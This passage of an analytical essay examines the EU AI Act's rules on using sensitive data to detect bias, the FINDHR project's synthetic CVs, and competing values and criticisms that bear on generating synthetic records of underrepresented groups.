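Article 10 of the Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online version that includes the 2026 amendments, requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether the data are representative depends on the system's purpose. They must have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on, which may not require including those groups equally or in proportion to their share of the population. A developer can combine several datasets to meet the requirement.

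The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used, as far as its purpose requires. CVs from office workers in Madrid may therefore be the wrong data for a tool that ranks warehouse workers in Rotterdam. This requirement comes closer to the social sense of "context-aware" than most technical papers do. However, developers only have to identify gaps in the data and ways to address them, but do not have to explain why a group is missing.

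Developers must examine the data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against them. They must also consider what the data are supposed to measure. For the hospital algorithm, that would have meant stating the assumption that cost stands for need. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 67*) extends the quality requirements to labels. But the legal scholar Marvin van Bekkum points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) that the Act never defines bias and gives developers no exact guidance on how to correct it.

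### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The permission to use sensitive data was originally in Article 10(5). Its first condition was that the developer could not find and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". The developer also had to secure the sensitive data, restrict who could see them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias was gone or the retention period ended. The developer had to record why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not work.

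The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) on 27 July 2026 and put a new Article 4a in its place. The conditions are almost word for word the same, including the one about synthetic data. The main changes are in who may use the permission and when:

| | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
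| Threshold | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Start of the permission | 2 August 2026 | Already in effect |
| Start of the duty to check hiring systems for bias | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system, as an employer uses hiring software. The European Commission proposed lowering the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter wording, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

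The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 4a is in a different chapter of the Act, so the postponement does not affect it. In December 2026, a company that makes hiring software may use ethnicity data to look for bias if it meets the conditions, but Article 10 does not yet require it to look. The duty will not apply to a tool already on the market by December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly, but tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits this use of data but does not require anyone to look for bias.

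### Privacy and the case for wider permission

A file that links people's names to their religion or sexual orientation can do them serious harm if it leaks. In *Synthetic Data*, Capasso and Arora mention that 64 countries criminalise homosexuality and suggest that synthetic records could be safer than real ones there. Van Bekkum adds that the risk of a breach grows the longer a developer keeps the data. In the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, "strictly necessary" means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim, and that the developer has defined the aim precisely. So a developer who can test for bias on a sample of applicants should not process every applicant's ethnicity.

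*The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives two more reasons for caution. Organisations could abuse a debiasing exception, and debiasing methods are immature, so people might give up some privacy without getting a fairer system.

The case of Breeze, a Dutch dating app, supports widening the exception. In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze could, and had to, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk under the Act, so, as van Bekkum notes, Breeze could not use the exception to comply. The European Union gave a similar reason for widening the exception: biases also arise in systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that score applications for public permits, and from the way deployers use a system.

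The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, accepted much of this argument. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026) supported the extension in principle, because an undetected bias may harm more people than testing for it exposes. They wanted to keep the strict necessity requirement and limit the permission to sufficiently serious harms. They also announced joint guidelines with the Commission, due in 2026, on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. Neither the opinion nor Article 4a explains how good synthetic data must be to count as effective.

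### A hiring model and an ethnic minority

Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs, and suspects that it disadvantages an ethnic minority. Synthetic CVs can replace real ones in some of the work:

| Step | Can synthetic CVs do it? | Who needs real people's ethnicity? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the testing software works | Yes | Nobody |
| See whether a name or birthplace changes the score | Yes, by swapping it | Nobody |
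| Add minority CVs to the training data | Yes, if they are realistic enough | Whoever builds the generator |
| Find details that act as proxies for ethnicity | Only those the generator reproduces | The company or an outside body |
| Compare shortlisting rates among real applicants | No | The employer or an outside body |
| Check that a correction worked for real applicants | No | The employer or an outside body |

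The law treats detection and correction together, but the table suggests that a developer should justify each step separately. A company might need real ethnicity data to detect a bias but then be able to correct it with synthetic CVs.

Proxies are the hardest part. Suppose the model shortlists 22% of applicants without a career gap and 2% of those with one. Among real applicants, 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority have a gap, perhaps because some had to wait for work permits. The model then shortlists 20% of the majority and 16% of the minority. If a generator gives 10% of the CVs in each group a career gap, the model shortlists 20% of both groups, and the test finds no bias.

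To discover the 30%, somebody has to know the ethnicity of real applicants. Public statistics are often a poor substitute. In van Bekkum's example of fraud-detection software for student grants, figures on ethnicity by postcode cover all residents rather than just the students with grants.

With only 200 minority applicants, the standard error on the 30% is about three percentage points, so the company could easily tell it from 10% if it thought to look at career gaps. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point difference in shortlisting directly, it would need roughly 700 minority applicants and many more from the majority. The pressure to use as little sensitive data as possible can therefore make the test too small to find the bias.

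### What FINDHR did

FINDHR, an EU-funded project with 13 partner organisations, has made synthetic CVs for this kind of testing. Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo (2025), in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools*, describe how. Between June 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,211 real CVs from 1,139 volunteers, who also reported their age, gender, religion, any disability, whether they were LGBTQ+, and whether they belonged to an ethnic minority or felt foreign where they lived. The team removed names, addresses and photographs, translated the CVs into English, and used 948 of them to generate new ones:

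1. The user asks for a job sector, a length of experience and a personal trait, such as membership of an ethnic minority.
2. The program looks for donated CVs that match. If it finds too few, with the threshold set at about 20, it stops, to protect the donors' identities.
3. It decides how many degrees, jobs and skills to include, based on the matching CVs.
4. It recombines degrees and jobs from those CVs, fills in universities and employers from similar donors, and adds skills that usually go with them.
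5. It rejects any result that looks too much like one donor's CV.

A research assistant then scored 2,218 generated CVs for coherence, and the team kept the best 1,730. The team intends these CVs as a benchmark for developers to check a ranking system for bias before anyone uses it.

The privacy threshold determined who appears in the dataset. No CV combines two personal traits, so none is identified as a minority woman's. The dataset also has no disabled people and no members of any religion except Christianity. The volunteers included 84 disabled people, but the threshold applies to each combination of sector and experience. If those 84 were spread evenly over the six sectors and four levels of experience in the final dataset, there would be three or four per combination. The threshold protects small groups from exposure, but it also excludes them from the synthetic data, even though they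 are the groups a developer would most want it to include.

For the company in the example, the relevant CVs are the 297 that specify whether the person belongs to an ethnic minority, and about half of those depict someone who does. But "minority" is a single yes-or-no trait, so a tool that disadvantages Roma applicants and favours some other minority could appear fair on average. The CVs also have no names, so the developer would have to add them to detect a bias that names trigger.

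The coherence check may also have removed useful evidence. The team left out careers that were possible but very uneven, such as a chief executive later working as an accounting assistant. It also counted a CV as incoherent if, for example, a graduate in web design and marketing worked as a motorcycle mechanic. Immigrants and people who face discrimination may well be more likely to work below their qualifications or outside their field. If so, a dataset without such careers makes a biased tool look fairer than it is.

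Saldivar and colleagues compared the distribution of each trait in their synthetic CVs, one trait at a time, with the donors' and found most of them fairly similar. They also asked online workers to tell real CVs from synthetic ones, and the workers were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Neither test shows whether a tool that ranks real minority applicants lower would do the same to synthetic ones. Running the same tools on both sets of CVs and comparing the gaps in ranking could show this, but that will soon be impossible with these donors because the ethics protocol requires the team to destroy the donated CVs after publication.

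### Showing that synthetic CVs are enough

The Act restricts when developers may use sensitive data, but it does not direct them to generate synthetic data or assume that it will work. Saldivar and colleagues read it more broadly, as recommending synthetic data as the first option for avoiding the use of personal data. Their own project used real sensitive data first, with the donors' consent. Van Bekkum argues that developers in general need a representative sample of real people to create representative synthetic data, so they may need the exception just to build the generator.

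Synthetic data can be validated only against real records, which creates a legal problem under the Act. A company may use applicants' ethnicity data only if synthetic CVs are not good enough to replace those data, but it has to compare the two to show whether the synthetic CVs are good enough.

The requirement is not entirely circular, because a company can often show in advance that synthetic CVs are not enough. It could point out that the available CVs do not cover the minority in question, or that nobody knows which details act as proxies among its applicants. This argument requires no sensitive data, and it seems to be the kind of reason that Article 4a asks developers to record. The company would need the comparison, and therefore sensitive data, only to show that synthetic CVs are enough.

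The documentation rules, however, encourage companies to use only synthetic data. A company that uses real ethnicity data has to explain in writing why synthetic data would not work, but Article 4a does not require a company that uses only synthetic data to show that the data were adequate. From December 2027, Article 10 will require an examination for bias, but without a standard for tests that use synthetic data, a company could pass an easy test and stop there. Guidelines could help by calling for evidence whether a company uses real or synthetic data.

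Real data is also hard to get. Consent, which played a large part in American enforcement over facial recognition, is a weak basis for collecting data in hiring. WIDE+'s *Report second panel FINDHR conference 2025* (2025) explains that jobseekers can't freely refuse a recruiter who has power over them. It also records FINDHR researchers' complaint that the exception mostly covered testing before release, not monitoring a tool in use. Article 4a has since extended the exception to deployers, so an employer can now look for bias in a tool it already uses.

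FINDHR's researchers also propose secure multi-party computation, which limits who sees the data. In a simple version, applicants from the minority answer 1 and everyone else answers 0. Each applicant's computer picks a random number, sends it to one organisation, and sends the answer minus that number to another. Neither organisation can tell what anyone answered, but when they add their totals, they get the number of minority applicants. If they repeat this for the people on the shortlist, they can calculate each group's shortlisting rate. *Just hiring*, a toolkit for HR professionals, describes it as effective and compatible with the GDPR. The technique still depends on real applicants stating their ethnicity, and some may not want to.

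## Which values should decide what is generated

A test on real records can show that generated data reduce a model's errors. It can't settle whose errors matter most, how a group should appear, or whether its members want to be in the data at all. The developers in the earlier cases all had to answer such questions, and their answers differ:

| Case | Whom they added | In what numbers | Shown how | Who decided |
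|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RoentGen-v2) | Both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups | Equal, as far as the generator managed | With the findings of a real patient | The research team |
| Portraits (Chameleon) | Groups below a threshold | Up to 100 each | Much like the existing portraits | The developers, though raters could reject pictures |
| Census records (MOSTLY AI) | Nobody in particular | About the real mix of men and women | Earning high incomes at nearly equal rates | The company |
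| Korean personas | Adults in general | Their share of the population | As language models imagined them | NVIDIA, then the researchers |
| CVs (FINDHR) | The donors' groups, if large enough | Whatever the privacy threshold allowed | With coherent careers | The project team |

Several different aims could guide these choices, and no dataset can meet all of them.

### Mirroring the population

To estimate how many Koreans stream video, a researcher needs a panel that matches the country's population or is weighted to match it. Personas drawn from official statistics suit that aim, even if they have other faults.

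Matching a population's proportions is much less useful for a diagnostic model. Asian patients supplied about 3.6% of the X-rays RoentGen-v2 learned from. A generated set that kept this share would contain about 20,000 images of Asian patients, not the 98,000 the team produced. The team would also have to specify which population to match, since the hospital's past patients, the people of Boston and the patients of the next hospital to use the software all differ. A group's share of any of these populations is also a poor guide to how many images a model needs to read that group's X-rays well.

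### Equal numbers

Datagen, an Israeli company that sold synthetic images of people for training vision software until it closed in 2024, advised that training data should "reflect the task, not the world" (quoted in Jacobsen, 2025, *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference*). By this it meant that ethnicities, ages and genders should appear in equal numbers, however common they are in the population.

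*Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) measures how close a dataset comes to equal representation by dividing the number of records from each group by the number from the largest group. When all groups are the same size, each has a representation rate of 1. For Asian patients, the rate was about 0.05 in the real X-rays and 0.63 in the generated ones. Chameleon was used for a more modest goal, reaching a minimum number for each group. It raised the number of Black portraits to 100 while the number of white portraits stayed at 560, which gives a rate of 0.18.

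What counts as equal numbers also depends on who draws up the list of groups. Datagen let its customers choose from African, East African, Hispanic, Mediterranean, North European, Southeast Asian and South Asian. A customer who ordered the same number of each would get East Africans under their own label and perhaps under "African" too, while no label clearly covers people from China, Japan or Korea.

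### Good enough performance for every group

A developer can instead set a standard of accuracy and add records until the model meets it for each group. How many records that takes depends on the task, as Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, found with census data from California. They trained models on one group at a time, with the same number of records each time, and tested all of them on Black women. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, where 50 is equivalent to guessing:

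| What the model predicts | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| A long journey to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, other people's records worked as well as Black women's own, so a shortage of Black women in the data would hardly matter. For public insurance, the best mixture of records from white women and Black men made up most of the difference. For journeys to work, the best mixture still fell short of Black women's own records. The margins of error are one or two points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, a developer who aimed for equal numbers would add the same records in all three cases, while the records that a developer aiming for performance added would vary from case to case.

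Under this aim, the X-ray classifier is judged by how many sick patients it misses in each group. RoentGen-v2's images reduced missed diagnoses, though one measure of the gap between groups stayed at 0.149. A hospital that wanted every group to reach a standard could count the reduction as progress. It would still have to choose the standard and make sure the model predicts the right thing. The health-cost algorithm predicted costs well enough for both Black and white patients, but cost was a poor measure of how much care they needed.

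### Repairing exclusion

How to repair a gap in the data depends on how the gap arose. For example, if motion-capture studios have been hard for wheelchair users to get around, a developer who wanted to repair that would build an accessible studio and pay wheelchair users to be recorded, even if rendered figures would make the model just as accurate.

In the hospital programme, ranking patients by predicted illness instead of cost treats equally ill people equally from now on. Repair might go further by placing a patient who went without proper care for years ahead of an equally ill patient who received it. Many people would object if the hospital used race to decide this, and the law might forbid it, but the hospital could use records of missed care instead. Generated records can help implement such a policy by giving some patients more weight, an approach tried in research on algorithmic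 reparation, but they can't show how much anyone is owed.

### Equal standing

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that people should ask whether AI depictions are just, rather than whether they are accurate. They draw on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets all its adult members deal with one another as peers. Fraser calls this parity of participation. It requires that people have enough resources to take part and that institutions not treat some kinds of people as worth less. One condition can be met without the other, as in Fraser's example of a wealthy Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi to stop.

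Engelmann and Susser see three problems with using accuracy as the standard for how AI depicts groups:

- **An accurate picture can keep people down.** When the scholar Safiya Noble searched for images some years ago, "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. That was roughly true of American hospitals, but it also reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job.
- **Somebody has to decide what is accurate.** A company that consults a group usually still chooses whom to ask, what they may discuss and whether their answers change anything.
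- **Groups have no fixed content.** Their members disagree, their customs change and their boundaries blur. A dataset that settles what a group is like takes one side in those disagreements.

On this view, an inaccurate depiction is unjust when it lowers a group's standing, but may be justified if it is deliberate and raises that standing. For example, adding generated women to the collection of chief executives until they make up half might help people see women as likely leaders. It might also suggest that women no longer face barriers, which is the usual danger of an idealised picture. Engelmann and Susser acknowledge this danger and a possible loss of trust, and think people should decide such cases together in public.

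Their argument concerns what AI systems show to people, and it needs some adjustment for training data, because no person has to see the rendered wheelchair users. The standing of real wheelchair users depends more on whether the finished product works for them than on how the rendered figures look. A self-driving car that fails to detect wheelchair users makes it harder for them to move about as other people do. Engelmann and Susser make a similar point about speech recognition that works badly for marginalised speakers. Good performance can therefore be part of equal standing. The figures' appearance becomes important again if somebody uses them to train an image generator.

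Fraser's standard rules out some images. If a community's leaders asked a developer to show the community's women only at home, the pictures might be accurate and the leaders might be the recognised authorities, but the pictures would fail the standard because they would lower women's standing within the group. In other cases the standard gives little guidance. Fraser says no algorithm can calculate parity of participation, and Engelmann and Susser present no measurements of how much images change anybody's status, so two people who both accept the standard can easily disagree about the chief executives.

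### Where the aims conflict

Suppose a hospital's specialists have time to check 1,000 generated images, and the diagnostic model performs badly for two small groups. The model would meet the hospital's standard for group B with 200 checked images, but would need 800 for group C, which is more varied. Giving each group 500 would leave C below the standard and give B more than it needs, while a split of 200 to 800 would meet the standard for both. But if the hospital had turned B's members away for years, someone who wants to make up for that might give B the best service the hospital can offer, even if C has to wait. And if B is ten times as large as C, mirroring the population would give B about 909 images and C about 91.

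For a diagnostic model, good enough performance seems the best of these aims, because patients benefit from correct diagnoses rather than from the number of images of people like them. Mirroring suits surveys and estimates. Equal numbers are rarely worth pursuing for their own sake, but they are a convenient starting point when nobody knows how many records each group needs. Repair and equal standing matter most when records affect who gets a job or a place in a programme, or when people will see the results.

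In *Synthetic Data as Meaningful Data. On Responsibility in Data Ecosystems*, Capasso (2025) argues that no single measure of quality can replace such judgements. Capasso proposes treating synthetic data as an analogy to real data, rather than focusing on how well they imitate or replace it, as developers tend to do. He suggests asking of any claim to high quality: "For whom? In what context? At what cost?" RoentGen-v2's X-rays, for example, helped most groups at the Boston hospital but did not clearly help Asian women, and they helped more at other hospitals than at that one.

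Capasso also wants the people who make and use synthetic data to share responsibility for its effects, to address past injustice as well as present bias, and to keep adapting the data as needs and values change. Under that last requirement, a panel of simulated Koreans that describes older people as unfamiliar with streaming would need correcting. These demands help a developer notice what a quality score leaves out, but they give no guidance on what to do when the answer is good for one group and bad for another.

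### What experts can and can't settle

Bhattacharya and colleagues want experts in the subject to control the generator. Ordinary augmentation can produce impossible records, such as an obese patient with a body mass index below 18. In their design, an expert first sees which groups have few records and how badly the model performs on them. The expert can then request records with a particular combination of traits, such as 50 diabetic patients in their fifties with high cholesterol and high blood pressure. Afterwards, the expert filters out records that don't fit, and can edit the rest to see how the model's prediction changes.

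The team worked out the design with five healthcare experts in Slovenia, in sessions of about half an hour. All five were keen to take part. The result was a clickable mock-up, so the study doesn't show whether the experts' choices would have improved a model.

The program could work against small groups because it marks generated patients as possibly problematic if the model's predictions for them are uncertain. Predictions are often uncertain for kinds of people who are rare in the training data, so an expert who removed the marked patients might remove the ones most needed. Experts' knowledge also has gaps. Doctors who read knee X-rays by guidelines based mostly on white British patients missed signs of damage that explained other patients' pain.

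Experts are the right people to judge whether a body mass index is possible, but they have no special authority to decide how many mistakes one group should bear so that another gets fewer.

### Generation by the community, and who gains from it

Whitney and Norman, who warned about diversity-washing and the loss of consent in facial recognition, suggested that groups could make the synthetic data that represent them. Members might supply and check examples, and also keep the generator, because a company that holds it can continue to generate new synthetic people after the consultation ends.

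Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, show how participation without such control could go wrong. They imagine Thuy, an activist in Vietnam who works to preserve the country's culture. A technology company pays her once to label photographs of Vietnamese objects so that its image generator will depict them properly. The generator improves, and the company charges for access. Thuy and her neighbours now have to pay for something their own work made possible, and they can use it only if their internet connection is good enough.

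She might still benefit if other people made better pictures of Vietnam. But Dalal and colleagues cite media research finding that visibility alone does not improve people's circumstances. A textbook publisher that used to pay Vietnamese advisers may decide it no longer needs them. Accurate pictures also make it easier to impersonate people or produce abusive images of them.

The story is invented, but the three researchers base it on their own experience of such projects. They do not oppose participation. Most of Thuy's problems come from the terms of the deal. Free access, a continuing share of the income and a licence that forbids certain uses would prevent many of them, but nobody can easily stop a publisher from dropping its advisers once good pictures are available.

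Members of a community that owns the generator can still disagree about what it should produce. If six of ten reviewers prefer one depiction of a wedding, a system trained on their combined ratings will favour it unless someone decides to keep the other version too.

It would be sensible for experts to decide questions of fact, and for members of each group to decide how the group is portrayed and what its data may be used for. Trade-offs between groups need to be decided by a body accountable to all of them, such as a regulator or a hospital board that includes patients.

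### Difference as a setting

Some critics object to the approach itself. Jacobsen thinks that developers of synthetic data are eager to produce differences between people, because varied examples make models stronger, and that many people misjudge the danger when they fear that algorithms erase those differences. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, reported that training on examples with darker skin gave a more robust model, perhaps because the task was harder.

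Developers first isolate a trait, so that they can change a face's age or race without changing anything else. They then recombine traits freely. Another Microsoft generator, for example, can give children beards. Finally, they treat an even distribution of traits as fairness. Datagen's advice listed ethnicity, age and gender alongside lighting and smartphone camera type.

This treats race as a setting that can be adjusted without regard to the history of race. When people protest that police use facial recognition against them, a company can reply that its next version will include more faces like theirs. Jacobsen argues that this leaves people little room to refuse the system, because every complaint is treated as a request for more varied data.

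The objection to treating race as a quantity is convincing where race matters because of how institutions have treated people, as in hiring or health spending. It is weaker for software that marks the corners of the eyes. Skin tone and lighting both change what a camera records, so a model trained on images that vary in both should make fewer mistakes. The objection also applies to data collected from real people, since a team that recruits 100 volunteers from each racial group is treating race as a quantity too.

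### Closed debates and public reasons

*Generating reality and silencing debate*, by Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024), examines how the promise of synthetic data affects public debate. A company that collects images of faces depends on people who can refuse, complain or organise, and it escapes much of that pressure if it generates the faces instead. It can then describe bias as a technical fault it has fixed, and the choices about whom to depict move into its own laboratories.

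Helm and colleagues sketch how a company might make training data for criminal investigations. Someone scripts a typical crime scene from statistics and the client's wishes, films it, turns the footage into data and uses a generator to produce more. If the script relies on a stereotype of who commits crimes, the people it describes bear the consequences, even though the company can say that nobody in the images is real. None of these people appears in the data as an individual with a right to complain.

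They do not measure whether debate has become quieter. The EU AI Act gives their worry some support, because it requires more documentation from companies that use real ethnicity data.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Why Synthetic Data Can Never Be Ethical*, goes further, drawing on the ethics of journalism. On this view, acting ethically means being able to justify one's actions publicly to everyone they affect. Once synthetic records have gone into a model, nobody can trace how they influenced a particular decision or remove them. Nobody can then give the people affected a proper account, so using such records can never be ethical.

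This argument would also count against real data, since people usually can't trace the influence of a single real photograph on a large neural network either. Fitzgerald accepts that automated systems already lacked accountability and says that synthetic data make it worse, but that isn't enough to justify "never". A public justification may not require tracing every record. The makers of the wheelchair pictures could publish the pictures, their rules for posing the figures, and the model's errors on real photographs, and defend them to wheelchair users. That would be a fuller account than most companies can give of photographs gathered from the web.

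Fitzgerald also cites a finding that more than half of the AI health tools authorised in the United States lacked clinical validation with real patients' data. But that count includes tools tested on real patients' records collected earlier for other purposes, so the finding is evidence of weak testing, not of widespread use of synthetic data.

### A false promise to underserved patients?

Baggio (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (*Bioethics*) that generated patients may harm the people they are supposed to include. Baggio imagines a study in which people from deprived areas make up 15% of the population but only 0.5% of the records. If the study has 10,000 records, 50 come from people in deprived areas. Reaching 15% would require generating about 1,700 more, so 97% of the "deprived patients" would be synthetic, based on 50 real people and whatever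 the generator learned from everyone else.

Baggio compares this to weather forecasting, where a model trained on data without strong tropical cyclones could not predict them from weaker ones. If deprived patients reach hospital later and with more untreated illnesses, a generator trained on data that barely includes this pattern will not reproduce it. Baggio also argues that nobody can tell whether the generator has made existing biases worse, because nobody can follow how it works.

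Synthetic data also makes consent harder. Patients whose records train the generator should agree to its use in depicting other people, possibly ones quite unlike them. Patients whose doctors rely on the finished model should know that it learned partly from invented cases. Doctors can't explain the generator any better than they can explain the model, and patients who face language barriers or have reason to distrust hospitals find it hardest to ask.

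Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard use the term "synthetic trust" for unwarranted confidence in models trained on synthetic data. Baggio thinks the worst result would be a false impression of inclusion, because a visible gap in the data at least puts pressure on hospitals to reach the people who are missing.

*Synthetic Data and Health Equity* (Gallon, 2024) adds a historical reason to collect data from people, even though this is slower than generating it. In 1985, a US government report estimated about 60,000 excess deaths a year among Black Americans between 1979 and 1981. It also found that national health data on Hispanic, Asian American and Native American people were limited or missing, and described these groups as hard to track. Gallon thinks this encouraged the idea that such data are naturally difficult to collect, when much of the difficulty came from how institutions had treated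 people. All of Us, a national research programme set up in 2015, has instead tried to earn trust by being open with participants. By 2024, nearly half a million people had given it health records, measurements and samples. Building these relationships can itself improve care, but synthetic data can be generated without building them.

A developer who doesn't understand a generator can still detect amplified bias by training a model with and without the generator's output and counting the errors on real patients from each group, as several of the X-ray studies did. Baggio's claim that nobody can detect it is therefore too strong, though it holds where no real patients from a group are available for testing. The warning about missing patterns applies mainly to bootstrapped augmentation, such as the Oxford team's failed attempt to generate X-rays of men with fluid around the lungs from X-rays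 that included no such men. An outside source can supply some of the missing patterns.

### Collected data are not neutral either

Rodriguez and Howe answered such doubts early with *In Defense of Synthetic Data* (2019). They argue that people treat synthetic data as second best because they assume collected data are clean and unbiased, which is rarely true. American income records, for example, show white men earning more. Correcting a model's predictions stops the model from repeating that pattern, but a manager who reads the uncorrected records may still conclude that white men are worth more. Correcting the data deals with both problems. They accept that somebody has to choose which patterns to remove. They want experts and people from the groups concerned to help choose, and they want anyone who uses the data to know what has changed.

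The same paper suggests that companies could treat signs of their own business practices as another kind of bias and remove them before releasing data. This might persuade companies to share data they would otherwise keep secret. But if a bank's lending practice is discriminatory, the same technique would hide the evidence from outside researchers.

Susser and Seeman (2024), in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data*, agree that people make all data through choices about what to record and how. They conclude, more cautiously, that the faults of collected data are a good reason to stop treating it as the gold standard, but not a reason to prefer generated data. A synthetic copy contains the choices behind the original records as well as those of whoever built the generator. They also argue that calling some data "real" and some "synthetic" encourages people to ask for consent and security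 for real data and to expect little of synthetic data, when both need scrutiny.

The burden of collecting more data from people is sometimes a better argument for generating records instead. If a developer wants 1,000 records from a group of five million people, one person in 5,000 has to take part. For a group of 50,000, it is one in 50. Collecting equal numbers therefore puts a hundred times the burden on members of the smaller group, who are also easier to identify if the data leak. In *Synthetic Health Data*, Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024) discuss this dilemma in health research, which needs more data about small groups of patients but threatens people's privacy by using their records. They see synthetic data as one possible way out.

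Synthetic data reduce the burden but do not remove it, because a generator still has to learn about the group from real people's records. Susser and Seeman point out that a generator that fits those records too closely can reveal them.

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky write that some generated faces can feel like blackface, in which white performers made themselves up as caricatures of Black people, but that collecting more real photographs of an underrepresented group may be exploitative. They ask whether generated faces might be acceptable if no person ever sees them, and leave the question open.

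### Objections that better records would not answer

It helps to sort these criticisms by whether they would still apply if the generated records were excellent, and whether they would still apply if the developer used real records from the group instead.

| Objection | Would excellent generated records answer it? | Would real records answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The records misdescribe the group | Yes | Usually, unless the measurements are biased |
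| Nobody in the group had a say | No | Only if people could refuse or set terms |
| Institutions feel less pressure to include people | No | Largely, because collecting means reaching them |
| Race becomes a setting to adjust | No | Not if the developer recruits by quota |
| Nobody can trace a decision back to the data | No | No |
| The system should not exist | No | No |

Only the first objection is purely about a bad method. It covers much of Baggio's case, and a developer can answer it with better sources and tests on real patients. A developer can also give the group a say without changing how the generator works. The last two objections apply to automated decisions in general, so replacing generated faces with photographs would not satisfy someone who thinks the police should not use facial recognition.

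The loss of pressure on institutions to collect real data is the hardest objection to answer with a better generator, because more convincing generated patients make it easier for a hospital to stop looking for real ones. But the objection applies only when generated records replace data collection. A hospital that used them while recruiting the missing patients, and published how many it had recruited, would keep itself under pressure. Neither Baggio nor Gallon measured whether organisations that generate records then recruit fewer people. One way to find out would be to compare hospitals' recruitment before and after they adopt a generator.
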